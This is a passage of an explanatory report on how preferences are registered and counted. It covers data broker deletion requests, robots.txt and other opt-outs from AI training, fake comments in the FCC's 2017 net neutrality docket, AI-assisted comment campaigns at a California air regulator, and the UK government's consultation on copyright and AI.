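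The agency's departing director, Tom Kemp, said that each user had on average obtained more than 200 deletions. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that the brokers supply this count. For each request, a broker reports that it deleted the record, stopped selling it, found it exempt, or found no match. A broker can truthfully report a deletion and still hold exempt data, backup copies and anything it collected from the person directly. Independent audits begin only in 2028. Meanwhile, the news organisation The Markup, in *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), asks readers to help test whether brokers comply. These volunteers can't show how common violations are, but one well-documented case would be enough to show that a broker broke the rules.

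A broker that ignored all 600,000 requests for a single day could owe $120 million, but the fines announced in August were far smaller and were for other offences. CalPrivacy fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, $116,490 for failing to register and for demanding part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out. Only a handful of people had tried to opt out, but Kemp said the fine showed that businesses must take the rights of "each and every Californian" seriously. That is the right way to treat an opt-out request, which is a personal instruction.

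Brokers must also disclose whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI or shared it with them, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). A deletion request can stop a broker from making further sales, but it can't remove the data from a model that a customer has already trained.

### Refusing AI training

Most training text comes from crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Since 1994 website owners have used a small file called robots.txt to list the pages they want crawlers to avoid. An owner can bar GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training data, from the whole site while letting search engines in. Google offers a separate name, Google-Extended, which owners can block to keep their pages out of training for Gemini models without removing them from Google's search results.

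Robots.txt has the same main weakness as Do Not Track, which is that compliance is voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, formalised it in 2022 as rules that crawlers are asked to honour, but the file cannot block them. In 2025 Taein Kim, Emily Wenger and colleagues at Duke University found from website logs that bots complied less often with stricter rules, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. Even if a crawler obeyed every rule, the logs would show only which pages it fetched, not what a lab later used for training.

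Whoever runs a website also controls its robots.txt file, and that often isn't the person who made the work. An illustrator can't edit the robots.txt of a gallery, shop or fan page that displays their drawings. The company Spawning tried to address this with a Do Not Train registry, where people could search a large collection of links to training images and mark their own. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed in 2022 to respect the registry in a future version, but no law required other companies to consult it. Many early entries came in bulk from platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. Developers could not tell whether the artist or the platform had chosen to opt out, much as advertisers could not tell who had chosen Do Not Track in Internet Explorer. The registry could also miss copies of a picture at other web addresses.

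A yes-or-no choice about AI training doesn't suit everyone. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind widely used licences for sharing creative work, opened its CC Signals project to comment in June 2025. *Introducing CC Signals* (2025) describes a short menu of conditions for reuse by machines, with a first release planned for that November. "Dataset holders" choose the conditions, so the steward of a large collection could speak for thousands of contributors who disagree.

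The organisation accepts that some of its signals will have only moral force. Its general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, said that a "single preference, uniquely expressed, is inconsequential in the machine age", and that people would have to make demands together. On that view, the signals are partly a petition because, unlike instructions with legal force, they gain influence as more people use them.

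In 2025 the IETF began work on a common vocabulary that would let a site accept search and refuse AI training in terms every crawler can interpret. Its drafts, like Do Not Track, treat silence as no stated preference. The group excluded technical enforcement from its work. A shared vocabulary would remove one excuse for ignoring a refusal, but labs would still need a legal or commercial reason to obey.

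European Union law supplies such a reason. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works that they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice for works online. Research organisations may copy despite a reservation. The EU's AI Act adds that providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, a duty that took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that includes a commitment to follow robots.txt. (The British government's proposal for a similar opt-out met fierce opposition from artists and publishers.)

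A clear refusal may have no legal effect. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the links used to train Stable Diffusion, for copying a picture from an agency's website when the site's terms forbade automated downloading. An appeal court in Hamburg rejected the claim in December 2025, partly because the ban was written in ordinary prose, which software could not reliably interpret when LAION made its copy in 2021.

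### Which requests a lab can grant to one person

An entry works as a personal instruction only if the person making it has authority over the item and the lab can follow it without applying it to everyone else. Some instructions also come too late for the lab to follow.

| Request | Who has authority | Can a lab grant it for one person? | What if the model already exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't train on my chats | The user, though the chats may mention other people | Yes | It applies only to later training |
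| Don't train on my pictures | The copyright owner | Yes, if the lab can find the copies | It applies only to later training |
| Don't imitate my voice | The person whose voice it is | Yes, if the lab can recognise the voice | The lab can block the imitation |
| No chatbot should imitate voices | No individual | No | The lab can block all imitation, for everyone |

Opting out of training has a deadline because a trained model doesn't keep each document in a separate place. It consists of billions of numbers, and training adjusts many of them slightly in response to each piece of text. The reliable way to remove a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which no lab will do for one person's chats. Methods that need less computation try to make a model "unlearn" particular material, but researchers have often recovered what it had supposedly lost.

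In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with consumer accounts whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to yes. Someone who turns the switch off later keeps their chats out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove those chats from models it has already trained. Because the switch was on by default, the share of users who left it on is weak evidence of how many are happy to contribute their chats.

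Labs can honor requests about what a model produces even after training it. If a singer asks a lab not to imitate their voice, the lab can compare generated speech with a recording of the singer and block anything too similar, even if the model learned the voice in training. Users lose only the ability to generate that voice.

Two people's voices can be hard to tell apart. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded very much like her own. OpenAI said that it had hired a different actor who was using her natural voice, but withdrew Sky anyway. If OpenAI's account is right, granting Johansson's request meant that another actor could no longer have her own voice used in ChatGPT. A lab therefore has to decide how similar a voice may be to someone else's and how to handle parody, but it can start after a single complaint.

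"No chatbot should imitate voices" is a different kind of request, because it would stop an actor from licensing their own voice and a patient with motor neurone disease from speaking through a copy of the voice they recorded before losing it. If a million people signed a petition for the ban, each would have authority only over their own voice, so the lab could block imitation of those million voices and still leave everyone else free to choose.

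A strong enough reason, perhaps preventing fraud, could still justify the wider ban, whatever other users want. A criminal who clones a teenager's voice to ask a parent for money is likely to choose a family that has never heard of any register, so blocking only registered voices would leave that family unprotected.

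## The 22 million comments on net neutrality

US federal agencies usually have to ask the public for comments before they adopt a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked about its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. It received about 22 million comments, a record, and investigators later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Almost all the people who wrote in their own words opposed the repeal, as did most voters in a careful poll, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway.

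### What an agency must do with comments

The procedure, known as notice and comment, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that agencies must consider every relevant submission and make it available in a public docket, the official file of the proceeding.

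The Act doesn't require an agency to do what most commenters want, but the agency must answer significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court described significant comments as those that, if true, bear on the decision and, if accepted, would require a change to the proposal. The comment "I oppose this rule" fails that test even if two million people send it. A single comment that the rule would cut off rural hospitals might pass, and the agency would need to answer that point only once, however many people made it.

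In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the lawsuit over the repeal, the appeals court in Washington upheld most of the decision but sent back three issues that the FCC had not dealt with properly. One was public safety. Santa Clara County in California, among others, had warned that emergency services rely on ordinary commercial internet connections. A few detailed comments, rather than the millions of short messages for and against, therefore forced the FCC to reconsider part of its decision. AI labs have no comparable duty to address objections, so if OpenAI ignores the best objection to a change in its Model Spec, nobody can ask a court to send the change back.

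Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, relied on the same principle when members of Congress complained about fake comments. In a letter (FCC, 2018), he wrote that if the agency decided by tallying comments, it would need only "calculators performing a simple count". He added that the FCC had never checked commenters' identities, because it gave no comment extra weight based on who sent it, and that its order did not rely on comments that merely stated a position.

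### Who sent the comments

Publicity strongly affected when comments arrived. In the Pew Research Center study *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many…*, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) counted 21.7 million online submissions between 27 April and 30 August. On 7 May the comedian John Oliver urged television viewers to defend net neutrality, and more than 2.1 million comments arrived from 8 to 12 May. Another 1.4 million arrived on 12 July, when websites held a day of action. Between 30 May and 8 July, an average of only 5,832 comments arrived each day.

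Many of the supposed senders of the 22 million comments did not exist or did not know that comments had been sent in their names. New York Attorney General Letitia James published the results of a long investigation in May 2021, which Arbel (2021) describes in *New York Attorney General*. Both sides of the net neutrality debate had benefited from fake comments.

| Who submitted the fakes | Number | Position | Names used |
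|---|---|---|---|
| Companies working for a broadband industry campaign | 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old student in California | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented |

Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details, to attract genuine supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Nearly all of these companies fabricated people's consent instead.

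BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign" That Spawned Millions Of Fake…* follows one of these contracts from a political consultancy to a second company and on to a small advertising firm. The firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016. Most of the other names came from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

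James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the organisers had ignored warning signs. The lead generators, much like bogus respondents in survey panels, did it for money, since faking a supporter costs less than finding one. The organisers wanted the numbers to give Pai what their internal documents describe as "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. They evidently thought a large count would be useful even though it had no legal weight.

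Some early attempts to measure the fraud were misleading because they relied on asking people whether they had submitted the comments in their names, which can reveal stolen names but not invented ones. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said…* (2017) describes a survey by a group called Startup Policy Lab, which put this question to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal said no, compared with 4% of the supporters of net neutrality. This made nearly all of the fraud appear to be on the repeal side, because the survey couldn't detect the more than 9 million comments in favour of net neutrality that were submitted under invented names.

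Hitlin and colleagues searched the docket for suspicious patterns. The most common "name" was Net Neutrality, with 16,983 submissions, and 7,513 comments gave the email address example@example.com. About 57% of all comments used either a temporary email address or one that also appeared on another comment, and only 3% had definitely gone through the FCC's email check. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived within the same second.

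Fight for the Future, which campaigns for net neutrality, argued in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that the Pew study lumped genuine advocacy together with fraud. The group had a point about the timing, since genuine comments could easily arrive together. The FCC's *Public Notice on Filing Comments on Restoring Internet Freedom* had encouraged organisations to submit large numbers of comments through its bulk channels. The comments in the largest burst, 475,482 in total, were almost all variations on a letter from battleforthenet.com, a site that Fight for the Future helped to run. In *Our Response to Concerns Raised About Our Analysis of the FCC's Net…*, Pew's Rainie corrected two errors but stood by the overall findings. Pew had already said in the original study that there is nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk.

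Repeated wording is ambiguous in the same way. Only 6% of the comments in the Pew analysis were unique, and the seven most common texts made up 38% of the docket. Much of the wording came from campaigns, but a person who sends a ready-made letter may fully agree with it.

### What people wrote in their own words

One way to avoid the fakes is to set aside every campaign comment, including the genuine ones, and look at the rest. The data scientist Jeff Kao did this in a HackerNoon analysis (2017). Removing exact duplicates left nearly 3 million texts, but many of these were the same letter with small changes.

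The most elaborate set contained 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal. A program had apparently written them from a template, choosing among several synonyms at many points in the text. A template with ten such points and five synonyms at each can produce nearly 10 million different comments. Kao found such sets by representing each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, averaged from the lists for its words, and grouping comments with similar lists. Roughly 800,000 comments belonged to no group.

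Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found three that clearly supported repeal. That puts opposition to repeal at 99.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.12% to 99.90%. Kao disclosed having been a summer law clerk for an FCC commissioner who supported net neutrality. But Kao also published the sample, and a few misread comments would hardly change the result.

*Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018), a Stanford University report, matched 646,041 of the unique comments to congressional districts. Districts with a Republican representative averaged 1,202 comments, and those with a Democrat averaged 1,846. Opponents of the repeal therefore lived all over the country, including rural areas where, according to some politicians, nobody cared about net neutrality. The difference between the two averages is harder to interpret, because people in Democratic districts may simply be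 more inclined to write to a regulator.

Some comments contained facts that an agency could use. A resident of Lolo, Montana, wrote that a slow telephone line was the only connection available, with no cable or mobile service. That household could not switch to another provider if its own slowed websites. The FCC could have investigated how many other households had no alternative, and the answer would have been more useful than another million signatures.

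### Right about the majority, wrong about its size

The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017) reports a poll of a representative sample of 1,077 registered voters, taken a week before the FCC's vote. The polling company had recruited them from a random sample of households. Before answering, each voter read a short briefing and an argument from each side, which experts on both sides had reviewed. Overall, 83% opposed the repeal and 16% favoured it. Even among Republicans, 75% were opposed.

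The unique comments had the right majority but overstated its size. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about 5 to 1 in the poll and by more than 300 to 1 in the comments. If the poll was accurate, opponents were about 64 times as likely as supporters to write a comment of their own, though Kao's confidence interval allows a range of about 20 to 190 times. The comments overstated the opponents' share by nearly 17 points, which is about the typical error from asking five voters at random.

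Self-selected comments can't be relied on even to identify the majority. If only 2% of voters had opposed the repeal, but were still 64 times as likely to write, they would have produced 57% of the unique comments. Most comments matched the majority view because the more motivated side happened to be the larger one, which only the poll could show.

The poll has weaknesses too. It measured opinions after a briefing, and many respondents had probably never considered the subject. Without the briefing, far more of them might have had no opinion. Even with it, some seem to have been unsure, since 48% found the argument for repeal convincing, three times the share who supported repeal. Still, the Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* reports a second poll, taken after the repeal, that included the FCC's own arguments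 and found 86% opposed.

Without a poll, which side appeared to have more support could depend on which comments an analyst removed. An opinion article in Morning Consult, *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate*, cites a study in which 69.9% of comments favoured repeal after fakes and unverifiable foreign comments were removed. The study was commissioned by Broadband for America, whose contractors produced fake comments using the names and addresses of real Americans. Those comments would have passed many checks that caught invented people and foreign addresses. Removing mostly one side's fakes can make the count more misleading than it was originally.

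The balance of comments had also shifted during an earlier consultation on net neutrality in 2014. After the first round, WGLT (2014), a public radio station, reported on an analysis that found too few individually written comments against net neutrality to show up on its map. In the second round, one organisation's campaign flooded the docket with letters opposing net neutrality, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *One group dominates the second round of net neutrality comments* (2014). The public is unlikely to have changed its mind within a few months.

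### Whether agencies should count anyway

One argument for considering the number of comments is that agencies don't decide only technical questions. Economists can study whether net neutrality reduces investment in broadband, but whether a rich company should be able to buy faster delivery than a small competitor is partly a question of fairness, on which telecoms lawyers have no special authority. It seems odd for an agency to make that judgement while ignoring what millions of people think.

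Mendelson (2012), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, notes that scholars have often defended agency rulemaking as democratic because the public can comment. That defence is weaker if an agency reads only the comments that lawyers and trade associations have the resources to write. A contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform likewise argues that agencies should take mass expressions of preference more seriously, and sees the waves of comments as a sign that people want to take part in government. A ready-made letter may be the only practical way to take part for people who lack the time or training to analyse a proposed rule.

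Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, makes the opposing case by asking what thousands of copies of the same letter add if agencies read comments instead of counting them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Does It Matter if Millions of People Send Comments to the FCC?* quotes a 2008 task force that thought hearing every distinct viewpoint was more important for an agency than hearing the same argument from many people.

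Agencies shouldn't disregard public values, but a three-day poll was a better guide to those values than the whole docket. A flood of comments can reasonably prompt an agency to commission such a poll, or to look more closely at an effect it had dismissed.

Mass campaigns seem to have little direct effect on rules. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), by the political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 campaigns during rulemakings at the EPA, the environmental regulator, between 2012 and 2016. The agency acknowledged the campaigns to a limited degree in its written responses, but they were not associated with substantive changes to its rules.

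The finding needs some care because a campaign that supports a proposal succeeds when the agency changes nothing. In a breakdown from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, environmental groups sponsored 411 of the campaigns and industry 198, and many of the environmental groups may have liked what the EPA was proposing. Campaigns may also work indirectly. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on agencies, considers whether they affect decisions through the elected officials who oversee an agency, in which case they would be working as pressure rather than as evidence.

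### Checking who is behind a comment

In June 2021, a month after the New York report, ACUS adopted recommendations that treat three problems separately. Mass comments are large numbers of submissions, often with identical wording. Computer-generated comments have text produced by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. A single comment can fall into all three categories, but a genuine form letter is only a mass comment. Free Press, a group that supports net neutrality, had urged ACUS not to treat such letters like fraud.

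For mass comments, ACUS recommends software that groups duplicates and encourages organisations to file one letter with many signatures. Staff can then read each argument once and still see how many people made it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) adds that agencies should say more clearly which kinds of comment would help them. Agencies can also try to deter automated submissions with puzzles such as reCAPTCHA. ACUS also wants people to be able to report comments filed in their name by someone else and ask the agency to remove the name or the comment. The FCC had only invited people whose names were misused to add a statement to the docket, which left the false comment in place.

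These checks would have stopped different parts of the 2017 fraud. At ten seconds per puzzle, solving one for each of the student's 7.7 million comments would have taken nearly two and a half years nonstop. Puzzles would have hindered companies less, because they had staff and could upload comments in bulk. But a confirmation email to each supposed supporter would have exposed many of the stolen names. Confirmation emails work less well against invented people, since a program can create an address and click on the link. The New York Attorney General recommended holding advocacy groups and their contractors accountable for comments they upload in bulk on other people's behalf.

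Pai's argument against identity checks is reasonable for comments that make a legal or economic case, since the merit of the case doesn't depend on who wrote it. It is less convincing for comments that report personal experience. The letter from Lolo is evidence about rural internet access only if somebody in Lolo has the connection it describes.

### When software writes the letters

Kao's method relied on the assumption that original comments take some effort to write. Language models have made that assumption unsafe. Farrell and Schneier warned in *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* in 2021 that the New York investigators had caught a relatively crude fraud, and that AI would make it possible to generate huge numbers of convincing comments. A model can vary the argument and the personal details as well as the synonyms, so grouping comments by meaning may no longer reveal a common source.

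A campaign in Southern California has since shown how hard it can be to tell what happened. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on rules to discourage gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It usually gets fewer than about five comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, and the board rejected them 7 to 5.

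The comments came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick offers tools for writing individual letters instead of identical ones. Its chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them agreed to send a message, which is not implausible.

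The headline overstates the evidence, because the investigation could not establish how the campaign had used AI. The more serious doubt is whether the supposed senders consented. The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small number of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The district reasonably said it had too few replies to draw a firm conclusion. Canary Media reports that environmental and health advocates have demanded a proper investigation, and three denials are enough to justify one.

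It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. People inside the agency thought the comments had almost certainly influenced it, and the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost. The board has both elected and appointed members, and 20,000 angry messages may matter to them as a political threat even if the messages are weak evidence of what 17 million residents want.

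The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, points to similar campaigns elsewhere. One used CiviClick to support a gas pipeline expansion in North Carolina, and another has used Speak4 to send letters about air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both platforms advertise their use of AI, but that alone doesn't make the letters fraudulent. If a resident with poor English uses a chatbot to help explain a real worry about heating costs, the comment is still genuine. California's 2019 law on bots requires automated accounts to disclose what they are when they try to influence people about politics or sales, but it doesn't mention AI or settle whether a named resident agreed to a letter.

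AI also creates a problem for agencies that ignore how many comments they receive and consider only the reasons given. A model can produce thousands of distinct objections, along with invented accounts of personal hardship. Staff must read each objection in case it is significant. Software can help sort them, but somebody still has to find out whether the hardship is real. The South Coast district tried to check by contacting senders after their messages had arrived, and hardly anyone replied. Asking each sender to confirm a message before it enters the record would shift the burden of verification to the campaign, which has a reason to make sure its supporters answer.

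## The British consultation on copyright and AI

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Its consultation drew about 11,500 responses, and only 3% of respondents preferred the proposal. Fifteen months later the government announced that the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred way forward, but it also declined to adopt the option that four in five respondents chose. Even so, the British case looks more like a success for mass participation than the FCC's repeal of net neutrality, which went ahead despite a hostile response.

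### Four options for copyright law

A developer who copies protected works in the UK to train a model usually needs the owners' permission. After consulting in 2021, the previous government decided to allow data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other material) for any commercial purpose, with no opt-out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It abandoned the plan after intense lobbying from the creative industries, according to Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*.

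The new consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options. Option 0 left the law unchanged. Option 1 required a licence in all cases, and might have extended to models trained abroad and sold in Britain. Option 2 was a broad exception for data mining, much like the abandoned plan. Option 3, which the government preferred, added to that exception an opt-out like the one in EU law and a requirement that developers disclose more about their training data.

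The government made its preference clear. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the government's warnings that option 1 would make Britain "a less attractive location for AI development" and that option 2 was "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors".

Anyone could reply to the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), online or by email. The office asked for reasons and evidence of the economic effects rather than conducting a poll. A songwriter whose income might depend on the outcome had an obvious motive to spend an evening on the form, while an accountant who might one day get a new AI tool a few months late had hardly any and probably never heard of the consultation.

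### Who answered and what they chose

The consultation received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the online form and 1,410 by email. About 80 officials read them all without using AI. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and many came from individual creators and performers. A smaller number came from the technology sector.

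| Option | Online responses only | Including emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Exception without opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Exception with opt-out (preferred) | 3% | 3% |

The online figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). It gives no percentages for individuals, creative businesses and AI firms, but we can use the table to estimate a rough upper limit for the technology sector's share. The department says that most technology respondents favoured options 2 and 3, which together got about 350 online responses. If those 350 include more than half of the sector's responses, the sector sent at most about 700, or 7% of all online responses.

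These are also percentages of responses, not of people or businesses. A trade association representing hundreds of companies counted once, as did a photographer who sent in a template response.

The fall from 88% to 81% shows how differently people answered by email. If the second set of figures covers all 11,520 responses, only about three in ten emails can have chosen option 1, and about as many chose no change. Many supporters of option 1 were happy with copyright law as it stood but wanted better enforcement, above all a duty on AI companies to disclose what they had trained on, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Citing the 81% as support for stricter copyright would be misleading, because much of it was support for making the existing rules work.

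Opponents of option 3, the government's plan, also wanted different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred a broad exception, while Google backed a modified version of the opt-out. Some of the 97% of responses that did not choose the plan thought it too strict on AI companies, which a reader who sees only that figure could easily miss.

### Whether organising made the result worthless

Artists did organise, and that could be used to dismiss the 81%. National Law Review describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders, and more than 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total, were based on templates that organisations or individuals had circulated.

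The templates did not decide the result, however. If a third of all responses had been templates choosing option 1, and the government had excluded them, option 1 would still have had about 72% of the rest and option 3 less than 5%. Excluding the templates doesn't remove the whole effect of the campaign, since people who heard about the consultation from a union may have written their own replies. But the templates are no more a sign of insincerity than the form letters on net neutrality were. A union's draft does for a freelance illustrator roughly what a trade association does for a software company. Anyone who ignores organised opinion on principle would also have to ignore techUK and the Startup Coalition, which answered for technology businesses.

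The consultation can't show what the British public wants, because people chose to take part based on their interest in the question. The progress statement includes no public poll for comparison. A useful poll would need a representative sample and would have to explain data mining and the four options before asking people to choose, as the Program for Public Consultation did with net neutrality. The 81% figure should be reported only as a share of the consultation's respondents.

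The responses still had some value, because the government had asked for reasons and got some good ones. Many respondents used a template to argue that an opt-out would hurt small creators most, since they were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from AI. Officials could check that prediction against what has happened with other opt-outs.

### Whether the people affected should count for more

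The opposite view is that the consultation heard from the right people. Creators would lose out under the exception, so it doesn't matter that they don't represent the whole public. This argument applies what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have argued that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it.

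Suppose a rule would cost each of 100,000 illustrators £1,000 a year and save each of 50 million other people £1. If everyone voted in their own interest, the rule would pass a referendum by 500 to 1, even though it would cost the illustrators £100 million a year and save everyone else only £50 million. A representative poll would likewise count a person who stands to gain £1 the same as one who stands to lose £1,000. Giving the illustrators' answers more weight is appealing because it corrects for this.

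But if the saving is £3 instead of £1, the gains come to £150 million and exceed the losses. A consultation would look the same in both cases, with thousands of replies from illustrators and hardly any from people with £3 at stake. Hearing from the affected group shows that the losses are real and who would suffer them. To learn whether the gains are larger, the government needs an estimate of the gains, which the people who would receive them have little reason to supply. (Money isn't everything here. £1,000 matters more to a struggling illustrator than to most people, and some artists don't want a machine trained on their work at any price.)

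The argument also depends on the respondents being the people who would bear the burden, which is only partly true for option 1. If Britain required licences even for models trained abroad, some developers might delay their products or withdraw them from the country. That would hurt British start-ups that build on those models and everyone who uses them. By January 2026 a quarter of British firms had adopted some form of AI, according to the UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some users did reply to the consultation, including researchers and museums, but the government accepts that they may not reflect the full range of sectors that use AI. Creators are the right people to ask how an opt-out would affect them, but they have no special authority over how much a small manufacturer should give up for their benefit.

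Even a government that wanted to hear only from creators would need a representative sample of them, and volunteers may not provide one. The impact assessment cites two surveys that show the risk. In one, from a musicians' organisation, 99% of the creators surveyed said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. In the other, from an organisation that collects royalties for artists, 22% said AI developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure. The surveys covered different professions and may have worded the question differently, but the gap is wide enough to make it risky to treat either as representative of creators in general.

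Creators' interests also differ. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, said that few deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small. Both groups can want licensing in all cases and still disagree about who should get the money. A union or collecting society could learn more about its members' views by surveying a random sample of them, including those who ignore its campaigns.

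Copyright has never given owners complete control over their work. The law already lets people quote from a work, use it to report the news and copy it for non-commercial research without permission, and the dispute is about whether to add AI training to that list. Many creators would say that the costs are irrelevant because the work belongs to them. UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that under copyright "consent must be obtained, never assumed". If that is right, the benefits to other people are irrelevant too. But neither the owner's right nor the number of owners who object can settle whether the law should make another exception.

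### What changed the government's mind

In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred option 3 because respondents to the consultation had expressed strong views, the evidence had gaps, and AI and other countries' laws were changing quickly.

Option 1 had the most support, but the government left copyright law as it was, which only 10% of respondents had chosen. It also decided not to extend the law to models trained abroad for the time being. Its main worry was that developers might withdraw their products. That argument came largely from the small group of technology respondents and appeared in a few hundred responses at most, but the more than 9,000 responses in favour of option 1 did not outweigh it.

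Respondents' arguments also did much to weaken the case for option 3. Creators said opting out would be so difficult that most works would remain available for training, making the plan hardly different from option 2. Several AI developers said that if opting out were easy, so many copyright owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. It was hard to meet both objections, because opting out had to be easy enough to protect creators but rare enough to help developers. The government conceded that it could not predict how many works would remain available.

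The economic evidence did not show that the plan would bring a large benefit. The government's own assessment had favoured option 3 in December 2024, but its impact assessment of March 2026 put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option and did not favour one. The government knew of no one training a leading general-purpose model in a British data centre. It doubted that the exception would persuade many companies to move their training to Britain, because they could rely on more permissive laws elsewhere.

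The size of an industry is a poor guide to how much a particular rule would help or harm it. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion, but £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies.

While the consultation was still open, copyright became a central dispute over a bill on the use of data, and the House of Lords tried to add its own provisions on AI. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, describe the compromise, in which Parliament required the government to publish a report on AI and copyright and an economic assessment of all four options. Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation* adds that the law set a deadline of 18 March 2026. The compromise did not forbid an opt-out, but it required ministers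 to defend their preference in public, with an analysis of its effects on individuals and small businesses, at a time when they had little evidence to support it.

It is unclear how much the volume of responses mattered. The creative industries had already defeated one exception through lobbying, the Lords would probably have resisted without the templates, and the dilemma over opt-outs would have been just as awkward with only 500 replies. Most plausibly, the volume put pressure on ministers by showing that thousands of people, some of them famous, would fight the plan, and it made a retreat easier to justify once the evidence turned out to be thin.

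### Since March 2026

Stopping a proposal has proved easier than getting a new rule. More than 90% of respondents who answered the question agreed that AI developers should disclose the sources of their training material. The government responded in March with a review of how creators can control their work online and plans to develop best practice, but no legal duty to disclose sources.

Edward Phelan's parliamentary petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for that duty in April 2026. In August it passed the 10,000 signatures that trigger a government reply, and it had 10,463 at one count. The government replied on 27 August, giving much the same answer as in March. It said that ministers were still considering a legal duty and would not change copyright law unless they were confident that the changes would work for creators, the AI sector and the wider economy.

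By the autumn it was unclear which minister was responsible for copyright and AI. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee that oversees culture and media, asked about this in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), dated 13 October. She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or appearance), which it had scheduled for the summer.

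On 30 November the performers' union Equity released an open letter asking for a legal right to object to unauthorised replicas. Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet were among the signatories. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) gives two counts of the signatures, more than 5,000 members according to Equity and more than two dozen people according to *The Guardian*. The smaller figure may cover only the well-known names. The proposed right would also cover politicians and the general public, so many of the people it would affect have no union to collect their signatures.

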